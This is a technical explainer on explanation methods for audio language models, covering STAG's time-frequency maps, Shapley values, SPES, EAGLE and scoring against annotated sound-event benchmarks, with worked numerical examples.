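SPES could in principle explain captions too, because its formulas need only a spectrogram to mask and the model's output probabilities. This holds even though captions differ from transcripts, where each word is itself a sound in the recording and the words follow the order of the speech. In a caption, "dog" names a sound, and the model can mention events in any order. At 0.2 seconds a pass, SPES's 20,000 maskings of the sound would take about 67 minutes for one clip, compared with two seconds for STAG's ten bands.

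Two studies have applied Shapley values, which also measure the effect of removing parts of the input, to audio language models. Both divide the sound only by time, which is consistent with STAG's narrower claim.

### Shapley values for pieces of sound

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. For attribution, the players are pieces of the input and the winnings are the model's score for a word. An experimenter adds the pieces one at a time and records how much each changes the score. A piece's Shapley value is the average of its changes over all possible orders.

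Suppose a clip has three segments. Segment A contains a loud bark, B a faint bark and C only a car. The probability of "dog" is 0.1 with no sound, 0.6 with A, 0.4 with B and 0.7 with both, and adding C never changes it.

| Order in which segments are added | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Contribution of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
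| B, C, A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

The values add up to 0.6, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.7. Removing A and B separately from the complete clip would give falls of only 0.3 and 0.1, because each bark partly makes up for the loss of the other. For $n$ pieces and a score $f(S)$ with only the pieces in $S$ present, the general formula is

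$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{j\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all pieces. An exact answer needs a score for each of the $2^n$ subsets. Three segments have eight subsets, but the 250 audio positions of a ten-second clip have about $10^{75}$. Even 50 segments would take about 36,000 years at a millisecond a pass. For STAG's ten bands, exact Shapley values are feasible. In the earlier example where either of two bands was enough for "cries", each band would get 0.35 instead of zero.

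For spoken prompts, Pozorski, Muszyński and Ganzha (2026), in *SGPA*, reduced the number of pieces by using whole words. SGPA (Spectrogram-Guided Phonetic Alignment) starts from a transcript, splits it into characters, and uses a speech recogniser to estimate when each character was spoken. It then moves each boundary to a nearby quiet, stable point, so that a cut is less likely to fall in the middle of a sound. Within a small window around the boundary, this is the time $t$ that minimises

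$$0.8\,E[t] + 0.2\,F[t]$$

where $E$ is the loudness and $F$ is how quickly the spectrum is changing. Finally, SGPA merges the characters back into words. To leave a word out, it replaces that stretch of the recording with silence.

Pozorski and colleagues tested SGPA on LFM2-Audio-1.5B, a small open model, with 100 one-sentence prompts in synthetic voices. They estimated Shapley values from a sample of subsets. With the female voice, SGPA cut the average number of passes from 2,552 to 59 and the time from about 30 minutes to 66 seconds. These counts do not match their stated budget of $3n^2$ passes, which would give 7,500 for about 50 native audio tokens and 147 for seven words. The reduction is by a similar factor in both cases.

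They did not test whether the values identify the words the model relied on. SGPA also needs a transcript, which a bark or an engine does not have. For captions, the pieces could be sound events found by a detector, but then the explanation could not separate sounds the detector merged or missed.

In *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music*, Morais and Fuentes (2025) cut the waveform into equal segments, which requires no transcript. They used as many segments as the question had text tokens, so a ten-second clip with a 100-token question was cut into 0.1-second segments. They silenced segments, masked text tokens, and measured the effect on the tokens of the model's original answer. They estimated Shapley values from ten sampled orders instead of all possible orders. The audio share is the sum of the segments' absolute Shapley values divided by the same sum over both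 segments and text tokens.

They tested two models on multiple-choice questions from MuChoMusic, a music benchmark, with and without a worked example in the prompt.

| Model | Accuracy with example (%) | Accuracy without example (%) | Audio share with example | Audio share without example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 44 | 47 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| MU-LLaMA | 30 | 32 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

The more accurate model depended less on the audio. However, taking absolute values makes estimation errors in either direction look like contributions. With equal numbers of segments and tokens, pure noise would give a share near 0.5, so MU-LLaMA's balanced result may partly reflect noise from sampling only ten orders.

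The task also made a large difference. When Morais and Fuentes asked Qwen-Audio to describe the clips, its audio share rose to 0.73. (They print this as 0.73%, but the scale runs from 0 to 1.) This suggests attribution to sound may work better for captions than for multiple-choice answers.

Morais and Fuentes also looked at the timing for 13 questions about a single sound event. In one clip, Qwen-Audio's answer mentioned a bell, and the positive values for "bell" were high where the bell rang and also at a piano note. The researchers think the note may have helped the model internally without being evidence that a listener would recognise. MU-LLaMA's high values were spread throughout the clips.

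### Searching for the smallest sufficient evidence

A Shapley value averages over many combinations, but a reader may want one small set of regions that is enough to produce a word. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, developed a search for such sets in images, called EAGLE. It divides an image into 64 regions and scores a set of regions $S$ by

$$F(S) = p(S) + \bigl(1 - p(V \setminus S)\bigr)$$

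where $V$ contains all regions and $p$ is the probability of the word when the model sees only the given regions. The first term is high if $S$ is sufficient for the word, and the second if the word becomes unlikely without $S$. To explain several tokens together, EAGLE adds up their scores.

In the "cries" example (0.8 with either band 4 or band 5, 0.1 with neither), the score starts at 0.3 for an empty set. Adding band 4 raises it to 1.0 because this band is sufficient. Adding band 5 raises it to 1.7 because the cry is now missing from the remaining sound. Both bands therefore count equally. But the scores would be the same if the model needed both bands together, so the score cannot show whether the bands are interchangeable or work only in combination. Shapley values have the same limitation in this example.

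EAGLE first tries every region alone and keeps the best, then tries adding each of the others, and continues until it has ranked all 64. This takes 2,080 trials, and each trial needs two passes because the formula contains two probabilities. Chen and colleagues compared the results with TAM's. The table shows how often a map's highest point fell inside the outline of the object the word named.

| Image model | TAM (%) | EAGLE (%) | Time for TAM (s) | Time for EAGLE (s) |
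|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 14.3 | 77.9 | 1.7 | 283.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 40.6 | 73.8 | 4.9 | 435.6 |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 46.5 | 77.6 | 4.6 | 377.3 |

EAGLE also scored best on tests that add or remove regions in order of relevance, but its search optimises almost the same quantities those tests measure, so the object outlines are a more independent test. TAM's results varied much more between models than EAGLE's. STAG's results may also vary between models, because its timing also depends on how well a model's internal states project onto words.

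Chen and colleagues also measure how far a word depends on the image. They add the regions in ranked order and sum how far the word's probability rises above its lowest point. Comparing the full image with no image can miss this dependence, because the probability may rise with the first regions and fall again as distracting ones appear. The same could happen with sound. If the bark raises the probability of "dog" and the engine lowers it by the same amount, scoring the caption with and without audio would suggest that the sound had no effect.

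Chen and colleagues tested EAGLE only on images. On a spectrogram, the regions could be patches like those in SPES, but the number of trials grows with the square of the number of regions. STAG's grid of 2,500 cells would take about 3.1 million trials, while a grid of ten frequency bands by ten one-second blocks would take 5,050. Each word also needs its own search, whereas one set of random maskings works for every token in a caption. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement to *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* that the greedy search limits how well the method scales.

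### Cost and detail compared

The last column of the table shows whether a method can link particular frequencies to particular times. Tracing a siren with a rising pitch requires this, because the evidence for it is in different frequency bands at different times.

| Method | Passes | Smallest piece removed | Links frequencies to times |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAG's band removal | 10 per clip | one band, for the whole clip | no |
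| SPES | 20,000 for the sound, 2,000 for the text | a patch of about 16 cells | yes |
| Bubble Noise, as tested against SPES | 1,000 for the sound | the area outside ellipses of 0.43 seconds by 31 bands | yes, coarsely |
| Shapley values with SGPA | about 59 per prompt | one spoken word | no |
| Shapley values for music questions | about 2,000 for 100 segments and 100 text tokens | 0.1 seconds in a ten-second clip | no |
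| EAGLE | 4,160 per word | one of 64 image regions | possible with spectrogram patches |

Even a small patch can contain energy from two sounds at once, so using smaller patches does not fully separate a bark from an engine. Removing a separated sound source would come closer to doing so.

For captions, the most practical alternative to STAG may be SPES with coarse patches, 20 to 60 per second of audio. With 1,000 maskings, this version scored higher in recognition than masking single cells 20,000 times. At 0.2 seconds a pass, it would take a little over three minutes per clip, and the patches may be fine enough for events that last for seconds. Cascone and colleagues did not compare STAG with SPES, so it is not known whether STAG's maps, which take much less computation, would match those from coarse patches.

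## Combining time and frequency into one map

SPES measures regions of the spectrogram directly, which takes thousands of passes. STAG instead multiplies the two profiles it already has for each token, one over time and one over frequency. This takes few passes but limits the patterns a map can show.

### From two profiles to an event map

Let $a_i[t]$ be the temporal profile of token $i$, taken from vocabulary projection, and $g_i[b]$ its spectral profile, taken from removing bands. The value for band $b$ at audio position $t$ is

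$$R_i[b,t] = g_i[b]\,a_i[t]$$

Such a grid is an outer product, in which every row is the same temporal profile multiplied by a different number. In an invented example with three bands and four positions, "dog" has the temporal profile 0, 2, 1, 0 and a spectral profile of 0 in the low band, 0.4 in the middle band and 0.2 in the high band.

| Band | Spectral value | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
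|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Low | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cascone and colleagues multiply the temporal and spectral profiles without rescaling them. The temporal values are raw vocabulary scores with no upper limit, while the spectral values are drops in probability and cannot exceed 1. A cell in the map is positive only if its temporal and spectral values are both positive.

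STAG then smooths each band over time with a Gaussian kernel $G$, a bell-shaped set of weights that add up to one:

$$\widetilde{R}_i[b,t] = \sum_{s=1}^{T} R_i[b,s]\,G(t-s)$$

The kernel does not smooth across bands, because each band's value comes from a separate removal. Its standard deviation is six positions, or 0.24 seconds in Qwen2.5-Omni. The same setting would smooth over more seconds in a model whose positions each cover more time.

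This amount of smoothing affects a bark much more than a car that passes for eight seconds. If the profile is 1 during a bark of 0.4 seconds and 0 elsewhere, smoothing lowers the peak to about 0.6 and widens the bump to 0.63 seconds at half its height. The bark would fill only 63% of the interval selected by a threshold at that height. Two isolated spikes less than 0.48 seconds apart merge into one peak. The formula also lowers values near the ends of the clip, where part of the kernel extends past the profile. Unless the software pads the profile, the value for a steady sound would drop to about 53% of its level at the first position.

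In the small example, a kernel with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 turns the middle band for "dog" into 0.20, 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 and the high band into 0.10, 0.25, 0.20, 0.05. STAG next divides the maps of all tokens in the caption by the largest value in any of them:

$$M_i[b,t] = \frac{\widetilde{R}_i[b,t]}{\max_{j,b',t'} \widetilde{R}_j[b',t'] + \epsilon}$$

As before, $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. Suppose "barks" has the temporal profile 0, 1, 2, 0 and spectral values of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 from low to high. Suppose also that "car" has the temporal profile 2, 1, 1, 3 and a spectral value of 0.2 in the low band only. The largest smoothed value is then 0.50, for "dog", so STAG divides everything by 0.50.

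To get one map per sound event, STAG merges pieces of words into whole words and uses grammatical links to group the words that refer to the same event. It keeps the largest value from any token in the group in each cell. The table leaves out rows that contain only zeros.

| Map | Band | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | High | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
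| dog | Middle | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| barks | High | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| barks | Middle | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Event "dog barks" | High | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Event "dog barks" | Middle | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| car | Low | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Adding the maps instead would give the event a value of 1.20 in the middle band at position 2, and events described in more words would look more relevant. Averaging could make those events look less relevant, since a word with no relevance would halve the map of "dog". Fucci and colleagues average when they combine the pieces of a word to check its timing, but the pieces of one word in a transcript share a stretch of speech. Li and colleagues score a phrase by its token that best matches the annotated object, which works for an evaluation but not for a clip without annotations.

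Taking the maximum also has a weakness, because adding a word to an event can enlarge the event's map but never shrink it. If the grouping assigns "passes" to the dog by mistake, the engine's frequencies appear in the dog's map.

### Patterns that a product cannot represent

Suppose the word "alarm" depends on a low beep at position 1 and a high beep at position 3. Removing either the low band or the high band lowers the word's probability by 0.3, and the word's temporal profile is 1, 0, 1, 0. Multiplying the time and frequency profiles gives the following map before smoothing.

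| Band | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.3 (false) | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 (false) | 0 |

The map marks all four combinations of the two bands and the two times, although only two of them contain a beep. It would be the same if the high beep came first, or if both beeps sounded at both times. Neither profile records which frequency occurred at which time, so multiplying the profiles cannot recover that information.

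In linear algebra, an outer product has a rank of at most one. Any grid can be written as a sum of outer products, and a method called singular value decomposition finds the sum that puts as much of the grid as possible into the first term, then the second, and so on. The sizes of these terms are the singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$, from largest to smallest. A common measure of how far a grid departs from a single outer product is

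$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

The correct map for the two beeps has $\alpha = 0.5$, so the best single product can account for only half of the map's sum of squared values. For a siren that rises through five bands and spends the same time in each, $\alpha$ is 0.8.

Hearing researchers use measures like this for receptive fields, which describe the frequencies and times that an auditory neuron responds to. In *Sustained Firing of Model Central Auditory Neurons Yields a Discriminative Spectro-temporal Representation*, simulated neurons with simple, localised fields were often close to a single product, while complex or noisy fields were not. *Idealized Computational Models for Auditory Receptive Fields* cites a study of the cat's midbrain in which about 60% of neurons had fields that separate into time and frequency. The others had slanted fields, which suit gliding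 tones, or several distinct regions of excitation and inhibition. Audio language models may behave differently from these neurons, but one could calculate $\alpha$ for their SPES maps to estimate how much detail a product would lose.

Thresholding creates another artificial pattern. A cell exceeds a threshold $\theta$ when $g_i[b]\,\tilde{a}_i[t] > \theta$, where $\tilde{a}_i$ is the smoothed temporal profile. For a band with a positive spectral value, this is the same as

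$$\tilde{a}_i[t] > \frac{\theta}{g_i[b]}$$

A band with a larger spectral value has a lower cutoff, so its marked positions always include those of every weaker band. In the map for "dog", a threshold of 0.45 marks positions 2 and 3 in the middle band but only position 2 in the high band. This difference does not measure how long the bark lasted in each band. If a door slam starts with a sharp high-frequency click and leaves a low rumble, and the click influences the model more, the thresholded map will show the click lasting at least as long as the rumble.

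An event with several tokens can avoid both limits. In the caption "A low tone, then a high tone", "low" and "high" could each have a correct map with one band and one time, and the maximum of the two maps would show the right diagonal pattern. This requires "low" and "high" to have different temporal profiles. The two occurrences of "tone" do not help, because vocabulary projection gives them identical temporal profiles. Cascone and colleagues make a similar point about sounds that overlap in time, which can have separate tokens with different spectral profiles. They also list the separability assumption as a limitation of STAG.

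### Why removing bands cannot move a token in time

The benchmarks that Cascone and colleagues use have annotated times but no annotated frequencies, so they reduce each smoothed map to a single profile over time. They weight each band by the sum of its squared values and then take the weighted average of the bands:

$$w_i[b] = \frac{\sum_t \widetilde{R}_i[b,t]^2}{\sum_{b'}\sum_t \widetilde{R}_i[b',t]^2}, \qquad \bar{m}_i[t] = \sum_b w_i[b]\,\widetilde{R}_i[b,t]$$

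These equations have a consequence for what the spectral profile can contribute. Smoothing treats each band separately and multiplies values only by fixed weights, so smoothing the product is the same as smoothing the temporal profile first:

$$\widetilde{R}_i[b,t] = g_i[b]\,\tilde{a}_i[t]$$

Substituting this into the weights cancels the temporal profile and leaves $w_i[b] = g_i[b]^2 / \sum_{b'} g_i[b']^2$. The projected profile is therefore

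$$\bar{m}_i[t] = c_i\,\tilde{a}_i[t], \qquad c_i = \frac{\sum_b g_i[b]^3}{\sum_b g_i[b]^2}$$

Because $c_i$ does not depend on time, projecting the map of a single token returns its smoothed temporal profile multiplied by a constant. For "dog", the constant is 0.072/0.20 = 0.36, and the projected profile is 0.18, 0.45, 0.36, 0.09. If the evidence for "dog" were instead a fall of 0.7 in the low band, the projected profile would be 0.35, 0.875, 0.70, 0.175, which has the same shape. Cascone and colleagues rescale each event's profile to run from 0 to 1 before thresholding, which removes the constant, so both versions would mark the same positions.

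So removing frequency bands cannot change where STAG locates a one-token event in time. Any improvement in that token's timing must come from the temporal profile or the smoothing. The same is true if the projection takes the largest value over the bands instead of a weighted average, in which case $c_i$ is the largest spectral value. This helps explain why switching between the two projections barely changed STAG's scores.

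The spectral profile affects how much a token counts compared with other tokens, because the constant $c_i$ is larger when the evidence is concentrated in one band. A fall of 0.4 in a single band gives $c_i = 0.4$, while falls of 0.1 in each of four bands give $c_i = 0.1$. A beep may therefore count for more than rain or applause, even if the falls add up to the same total.

Removing bands can change the timing of an event with several tokens by shifting the balance between the tokens' temporal profiles. The constants for "dog" and "barks" are 0.36 and 0.18, and the combined profile follows "dog", peaking at position 2. If the constants were swapped, it would follow "barks" and peak at position 3. At any given position, however, the event's value is still a multiple of one token's profile.

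Another exception is a token whose spectral profile is zero in every band. Its map is blank, so STAG loses its timing, however clear the temporal profile was. This would happen to "cries" in the earlier example, where the model could recognise the sound from either of two bands. Exact zeros in all ten bands may be rare in practice. Suppose the sound does not support a word, and removing each band is equally likely to raise or lower the word's probability, independently of the other bands. All ten removals would then fail to lower it only once in 1,024 cases. If removing just one band lowers the probability by 0.0001, the map keeps the temporal profile's shape, and rescaling the event restores its full height. A one-token event with almost no support from the sound can therefore get the same marked interval as one with strong support.

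The derivation also depends on which smoothing filter is used. Some versions of STAG that Cascone and colleagues tested use the rank Gaussian filter from TAM, which sorts the values in a window and sets the weights according to the spread of those values. If the window covers several bands, sorting mixes their values, and the result may no longer be a product. A window within one band would preserve the product, because multiplying every value by the same number changes neither their order nor their relative spread.

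### One scale for the whole caption

Dividing all maps by the same number preserves the ratios between tokens. If the strongest cell for "the" is a fiftieth of the strongest cell for "dog", it stays a fiftieth, and the map of "the" looks almost blank. Scaling each token separately would lose this difference. *Listening with Attention* (2026), which presents a method for speech recognition, makes each token's values over time add up to one, so every token has the same total relevance. Fucci and colleagues standardise each token's map to the same mean and spread, to stop a few tokens from dominating the combined map for a whole sentence.

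The table applies these rules to invented values over four positions.

| Rule | dog | the |
|---|---|---|
| Values before scaling | 0.20, 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Shared maximum | 0.40, 1.00, 0.80, 0.20 | 0.02, 0.04, 0.02, 0.02 |
| Each token adds up to one | 0.17, 0.42, 0.33, 0.08 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 |
| Same mean and spread | −0.63, 1.26, 0.63, −1.26 | −0.58, 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 |

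With the same mean and spread, "the" even has a higher peak than "dog". A shared maximum is better for showing which words the sound supported.

However, one strong token can make the rest hard to see. If the smoothed map of "siren" peaks at 3.0 and that of "dog" at 0.3, no cell for "dog" exceeds 0.1 after scaling. In a caption without the siren, the same evidence for "dog" could reach 1.0. Brightness is therefore comparable between words in one caption but not between captions. A shared scale also hides weak support for the whole caption. If a model generated every word from patterns in text rather than from the sound, and the largest value in any map was 0.001, that cell would still appear at nearly full brightness. Reporting the number STAG divides by would reveal this weakness.

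The dominant token may not name a sound. When Li and colleagues plotted plain projection maps for an image caption, the word "with" and the full stop had such high values that they overshadowed the objects. Multiplying by the spectral profile should reduce this problem in STAG. If "with" has a temporal peak of 20 and removing a band lowers its probability by 0.002, the product is 0.04. For "dog", a peak of 5 and a fall of 0.3 give 1.5. But the probability of "with" can also depend on the sound, for instance if removing a band makes "while" more likely instead. If the probability of "with" fell by 0.1, its product would be 2.0 and would set the scale for the whole caption.

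Smoothing before scaling also weakens short sounds more than long ones. A spike at a single position keeps only about 7% of its height after smoothing, while the middle of a three-second plateau keeps nearly all of its height. A click can therefore look fifteen times weaker than a hum with the same raw values.

### What a more detailed map would need

To link frequencies to times, an experimenter has to remove a band at some times and leave it in place at others. Instead of testing every cell of the grid, they could use the temporal profiles to choose a few time spans and remove each band only within them. If $g_i^{(k)}[b]$ is the fall in the token's probability when band $b$ is missing from span $k$, the map becomes

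$$R_i[b,t] = g_i^{(k)}[b]\,a_i[t] \quad \text{for } t \text{ in span } k$$

Each span now has its own spectral profile. The two-beep example takes six passes, one for each combination of three bands and two spans. Removing the low band during the high beep has no effect, so the two false cells disappear, provided the model's output depends on both beeps.

The table compares the cost for ten bands, again assuming 0.2 seconds a pass and leaving out the pass with the original recording.

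| Where the bands are removed | Passes | Time (s) | Changes in frequency it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole clip, as in STAG | 10 | 2 | none |
| Four marked spans | 40 | 8 | from one span to another |
| Ten one-second blocks | 100 | 20 | from one second to the next |
| All 250 audio positions | 2,500 | 500 | from one position to the next |

Each pass covers the whole caption, so spans chosen for one word also provide measurements for the others. A rising siren would need shorter spans because its frequencies change within a single marked interval. Cutting three seconds of siren into half-second pieces would take 60 passes.

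Local removal would also make the timing more reliable. If the temporal profile of "dog" had a false peak at 7 seconds and removing the bands there had no effect, the peak would disappear from the map. Band removal could therefore change where STAG locates even a one-token event. But it would not reveal evidence at times the temporal profile had missed, so an experimenter would also have to test some unmarked spans. Widening each span slightly would also help, because the encoder spreads information across neighbouring positions.

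Evidence that repeats over time is harder to handle. If a dog barks twice and either bark is enough for the model to write "dog", removing a frequency band from one bark may have no effect, while removing it from the whole clip would. The experimenter would therefore need to run the model with the band removed from one span, from several spans at once, and from the whole clip.

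## Scoring the maps against annotated sound events

STAG produces a map for each event in a caption. Cascone and colleagues compare each map's timing with start and end times from four collections of annotated recordings, which measures the maps' plausibility but not their faithfulness.

### The four benchmarks

AudioSet-Strong, the largest collection, contains ten-second excerpts from video soundtracks. Hershey, Ellis and colleagues (2021) describe the annotation in *The Benefit Of Temporally-Strong Labels In Audio Event Classification*. Annotators looked at a spectrogram of each clip, marked the time region of every sound they noticed, and chose the most specific label from a list. Hershey and colleagues wanted to repeat the review of each clip until a reviewer made no changes, but even five rounds rarely produced complete agreement, so they used one round. They estimate from informal spot-checks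 that the times are precise to about 0.1 seconds, and they did not measure how closely two annotators agree.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2024) produced the clips in *AudioTime* automatically. They cut stretches with a single sound out of AudioSet-Strong and used two models to discard those whose sound did not fit the label, which left 1,206 of 2,671 stretches for the test clips. Software then mixed these into clips of up to ten seconds and recorded when each sound began and ended, so nobody had to judge the times by ear in the finished mix. The 500 clips that Cascone and colleagues used have two events each, which matches AudioTime's test set for the order of events. The filtering favours clear, typical sounds, which probably makes AudioTime the easiest of the four benchmarks.

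Xu, Dinkel and colleagues (2021) built AudioGrounding from captions that people had written for AudioSet clips, as they describe in *Text-to-Audio Grounding*. Software extracted phrases such as "a dog barks" from the captions. Annotators then merged the phrases for each sound and marked every stretch in which it occurred. Most stretches last less than two seconds, but sounds such as wind and trains often fill the whole clip. Cascone and colleagues report 492 test clips, while the 2021 paper lists only 70, so Cascone and colleagues probably used a later version of the dataset.

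The recordings in *TACOS* (Primus, Schmid and Widmer, 2025) are longer, at 15 to 30 seconds, and come from the sound-sharing site Freesound. 337 students marked regions and described each in a sentence, which a language model then cleaned up. In one recording, the first student marked a train's horn from 0 to 2.61 seconds and the second from 0.04 to 1.75. Their overlap is 65% of the time covered by either region. For the train passing by, the first student marked 2.62 to 20.85 seconds. The second marked only 1.76 to 2.97 and used another region for the train moving away. By the same measure, the two regions for the train passing by overlap by just 2%, although the students described it in similar words.

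| Benchmark | Test clips | Length (s) | Origin of the sound | Origin of the times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioTime | 500 | up to 10 | segments of AudioSet-Strong | software that mixed the clips |
| AudioGrounding | 492 | up to 10 | AudioSet | annotators, for phrases from captions |
| TACOS | 2,000 | 15–30 | Freesound | students, for their own descriptions |
| AudioSet-Strong | 14,045 | 10 | AudioSet | annotators, for labels from a list |

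Three of the four benchmarks use sound from AudioSet, so similar results on them are weaker evidence than similar results on unrelated collections would be. The benchmarks' makers also didn't design them to test explanations. According to *TAG-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark for models that report times, AudioTime and TACOS mainly serve research on controlling the timing of generated sound and on learning joint representations of language and audio. None of the four benchmarks marks which frequencies a sound occupies.

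### From a caption to a score

The scoring combines two measures that Li and colleagues introduced for images, one for words that name something and one for words such as "the". The audio version has six steps.

1. Match each event in the caption to an annotated label. The scorer first looks for a shared word in its dictionary form, so "barks" matches "bark". If that fails, it tries synonyms, and then compares the two phrases with a model that turns sentences into vectors, accepting a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.
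2. Reduce the map of each token to a profile over time, take the largest value of the event's tokens at each position, and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1.
3. Mark the positions above an Otsu threshold.
4. Divide the time that the marked and annotated stretches share by the time that either covers. This is the Event-tIoU, and its average over all matched events is the localisation score $E$.
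5. For each function word, calculate the share of positions that stay below a threshold. The average is the function-word silence $S$.
6. Combine the two averages into their harmonic mean, Event-F1, which equals $2ES/(E+S)$.

To find the Otsu threshold in step 3, the scorer calculates, for every possible cut between low and high values,

$$\omega_{\text{low}}\;\omega_{\text{high}}\,(\mu_{\text{high}} - \mu_{\text{low}})^2$$

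where each $\omega$ is the share of positions in a group and each $\mu$ is the group's mean value. It chooses the cut with the largest result. Suppose a dog barks from 2 to 5 seconds in a ten-second clip, and the profile of the event has these ten values, one per second: 0.1, 0, 0.3, 0.8, 1.0, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.1. The table compares three of the possible cuts.

| Cut | Variance between groups | Stretch marked (s) | Shared time (s) | Combined time (s) | Event-tIoU |
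|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| between 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.091 | 2–6 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| between 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.109 | 3–6 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| between 0.7 and 0.8 | 0.081 | 3–5 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |

The Otsu method picks the middle cut, which gives the event a score of 0.50. Either of the other cuts would have given a higher score with the same profile. Otsu does not use the annotation, so the cut is not chosen to favour any explanation method, but a score still depends on how well the shape of a profile suits this kind of cut.

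The method also marks part of the clip whenever the profile is not completely flat. If a profile is noise with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cut falls near 0.5 and the method marks about half of the clip. An event can therefore score above zero even if the model used no sound for it.

For function words, the threshold is the average of the Otsu thresholds for the events in the same caption, on a scale that all the words share. If "the" stays below this threshold at nine of ten positions, its silence score is 0.9. With a localisation score of 0.50, this gives an Event-F1 of 0.64. Event-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so a method cannot do well by leaving every word silent.

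Step 5 assumes that function words need no support from the sound. This is reasonable for "the", but less so for "while", which a model may output because two sounds overlap. A faithful map for "while" could therefore lower the silence score.

### STAG and ten other methods

Cascone and colleagues compared STAG with ten other methods on captions from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, the smaller version of the model described at the start. For this comparison they accepted only matches between the words themselves, so that every method was scored on the same events. The table gives the localisation scores, in per cent, for STAG and four of the other methods.

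| Method | AudioTime | AudioGrounding | TACOS | AudioSet-Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAG | 54.42 | 42.45 | 40.37 | 38.66 |
| TAM | 42.00 | 27.00 | 24.65 | 23.09 |
| Grad-CAM | 33.68 | 29.61 | 30.02 | 31.08 |
| Raw attention | 1.88 | 2.14 | 1.01 | 2.26 |
| LayerCAM | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

STAG beats the best of its ten competitors by 7.58 to 12.84 points, and by 8.70 to 14.33 points in Event-F1. The strongest competitor is TAM on AudioTime and Grad-CAM on the other three benchmarks. STAG's timing is still rough. If an event lasts three seconds and the marked stretch is equally long, a score of 42% means the stretch starts about 1.2 seconds too early or too late.

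Raw attention gets about 2% because the Otsu threshold marks only its few sharp peaks, as in the earlier example of the two-second bark. For the same reason, its function words get silence scores of 98.32% to 99.30%. For attention rollout on images, Li and colleagues measured 5.74% on objects and 96.5% on function words. A high silence score can therefore come from any sparse profile. Also calculating silence scores for words such as "dog" would show whether a method treats them differently from function words.

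LayerCAM fails for the opposite reason. Its profiles are flat, so no threshold can separate high values from low ones, and no stretch is marked. Its silence score is also zero, although a flat profile could equally count as complete silence. The scoring takes the threshold for function words from the events, and events without a valid threshold may have left nothing to compare.

The choice of model may also favour STAG. Cascone and colleagues first ran STAG on eight models, then chose Qwen2.5-Omni-3B for the comparison because STAG scored well on it for a model of its size. They did not select a model this way for the other methods. Testing all the methods on a second model would show how much this matters.

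### Which part of STAG improves the timing

Cascone and colleagues also built STAG up from TAM's settings in four steps. The table gives Event-F1 in per cent. These scores use all three kinds of matching, so they differ slightly from those in the main comparison.

| Version | AudioTime | AudioGrounding | TACOS | AudioSet-Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing only, with TAM's subtraction and filter | 54.99 | 40.13 | 33.91 | 35.67 |
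| Band removal added | 56.68 | 45.80 | 38.50 | 41.61 |
| Subtraction dropped | 57.72 | 48.43 | 41.79 | 44.24 |
| Filter replaced by smoothing over time | 65.73 | 56.91 | 49.05 | 52.06 |
| Weighted average over bands (STAG) | 65.99 | 57.05 | 49.19 | 52.10 |

Replacing the filter raises the score more than any other change on every benchmark, by 7.26 to 8.48 points. Almost all of this gain comes from better localisation, which rises by 6.64 to 9.41 points. Function-word silence hardly changes, except for a small fall on AudioSet-Strong. Dropping TAM's subtraction adds another 1.04 to 3.29 points, although the same subtraction clearly improved results for images.

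On images, an ordinary Gaussian filter did about as well as TAM's own, so the difference in audio may come more from the filters' widths than from their types. Li and colleagues used a window three patches wide. If Cascone and colleagues kept that size, the window covered 0.12 seconds of sound, whereas STAG's smoothing still gives substantial weight to points a quarter of a second from the centre. Running TAM's filter with a wider window would test this explanation.

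Adding band removal raises Event-F1 by 1.69 to 5.94 points, but it also changes how the scoring reduces a map to a profile over time, so the gain has two possible causes. On AudioTime, silence improves by 4.64 points but localisation by only 0.80, which fits the idea that multiplying by the spectral profile mainly weakens words that do not depend on the sound. On the other three benchmarks, localisation improves by 3.35 to 4.45 points.

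None of the versions smooths over time without also removing bands. This is the most important gap in the comparison, because smoothing gives the largest gain and, as shown earlier, removing bands generally cannot change where STAG locates a one-token event. Until someone tests such a version, the improvement in timing is not evidence that using frequencies helps.

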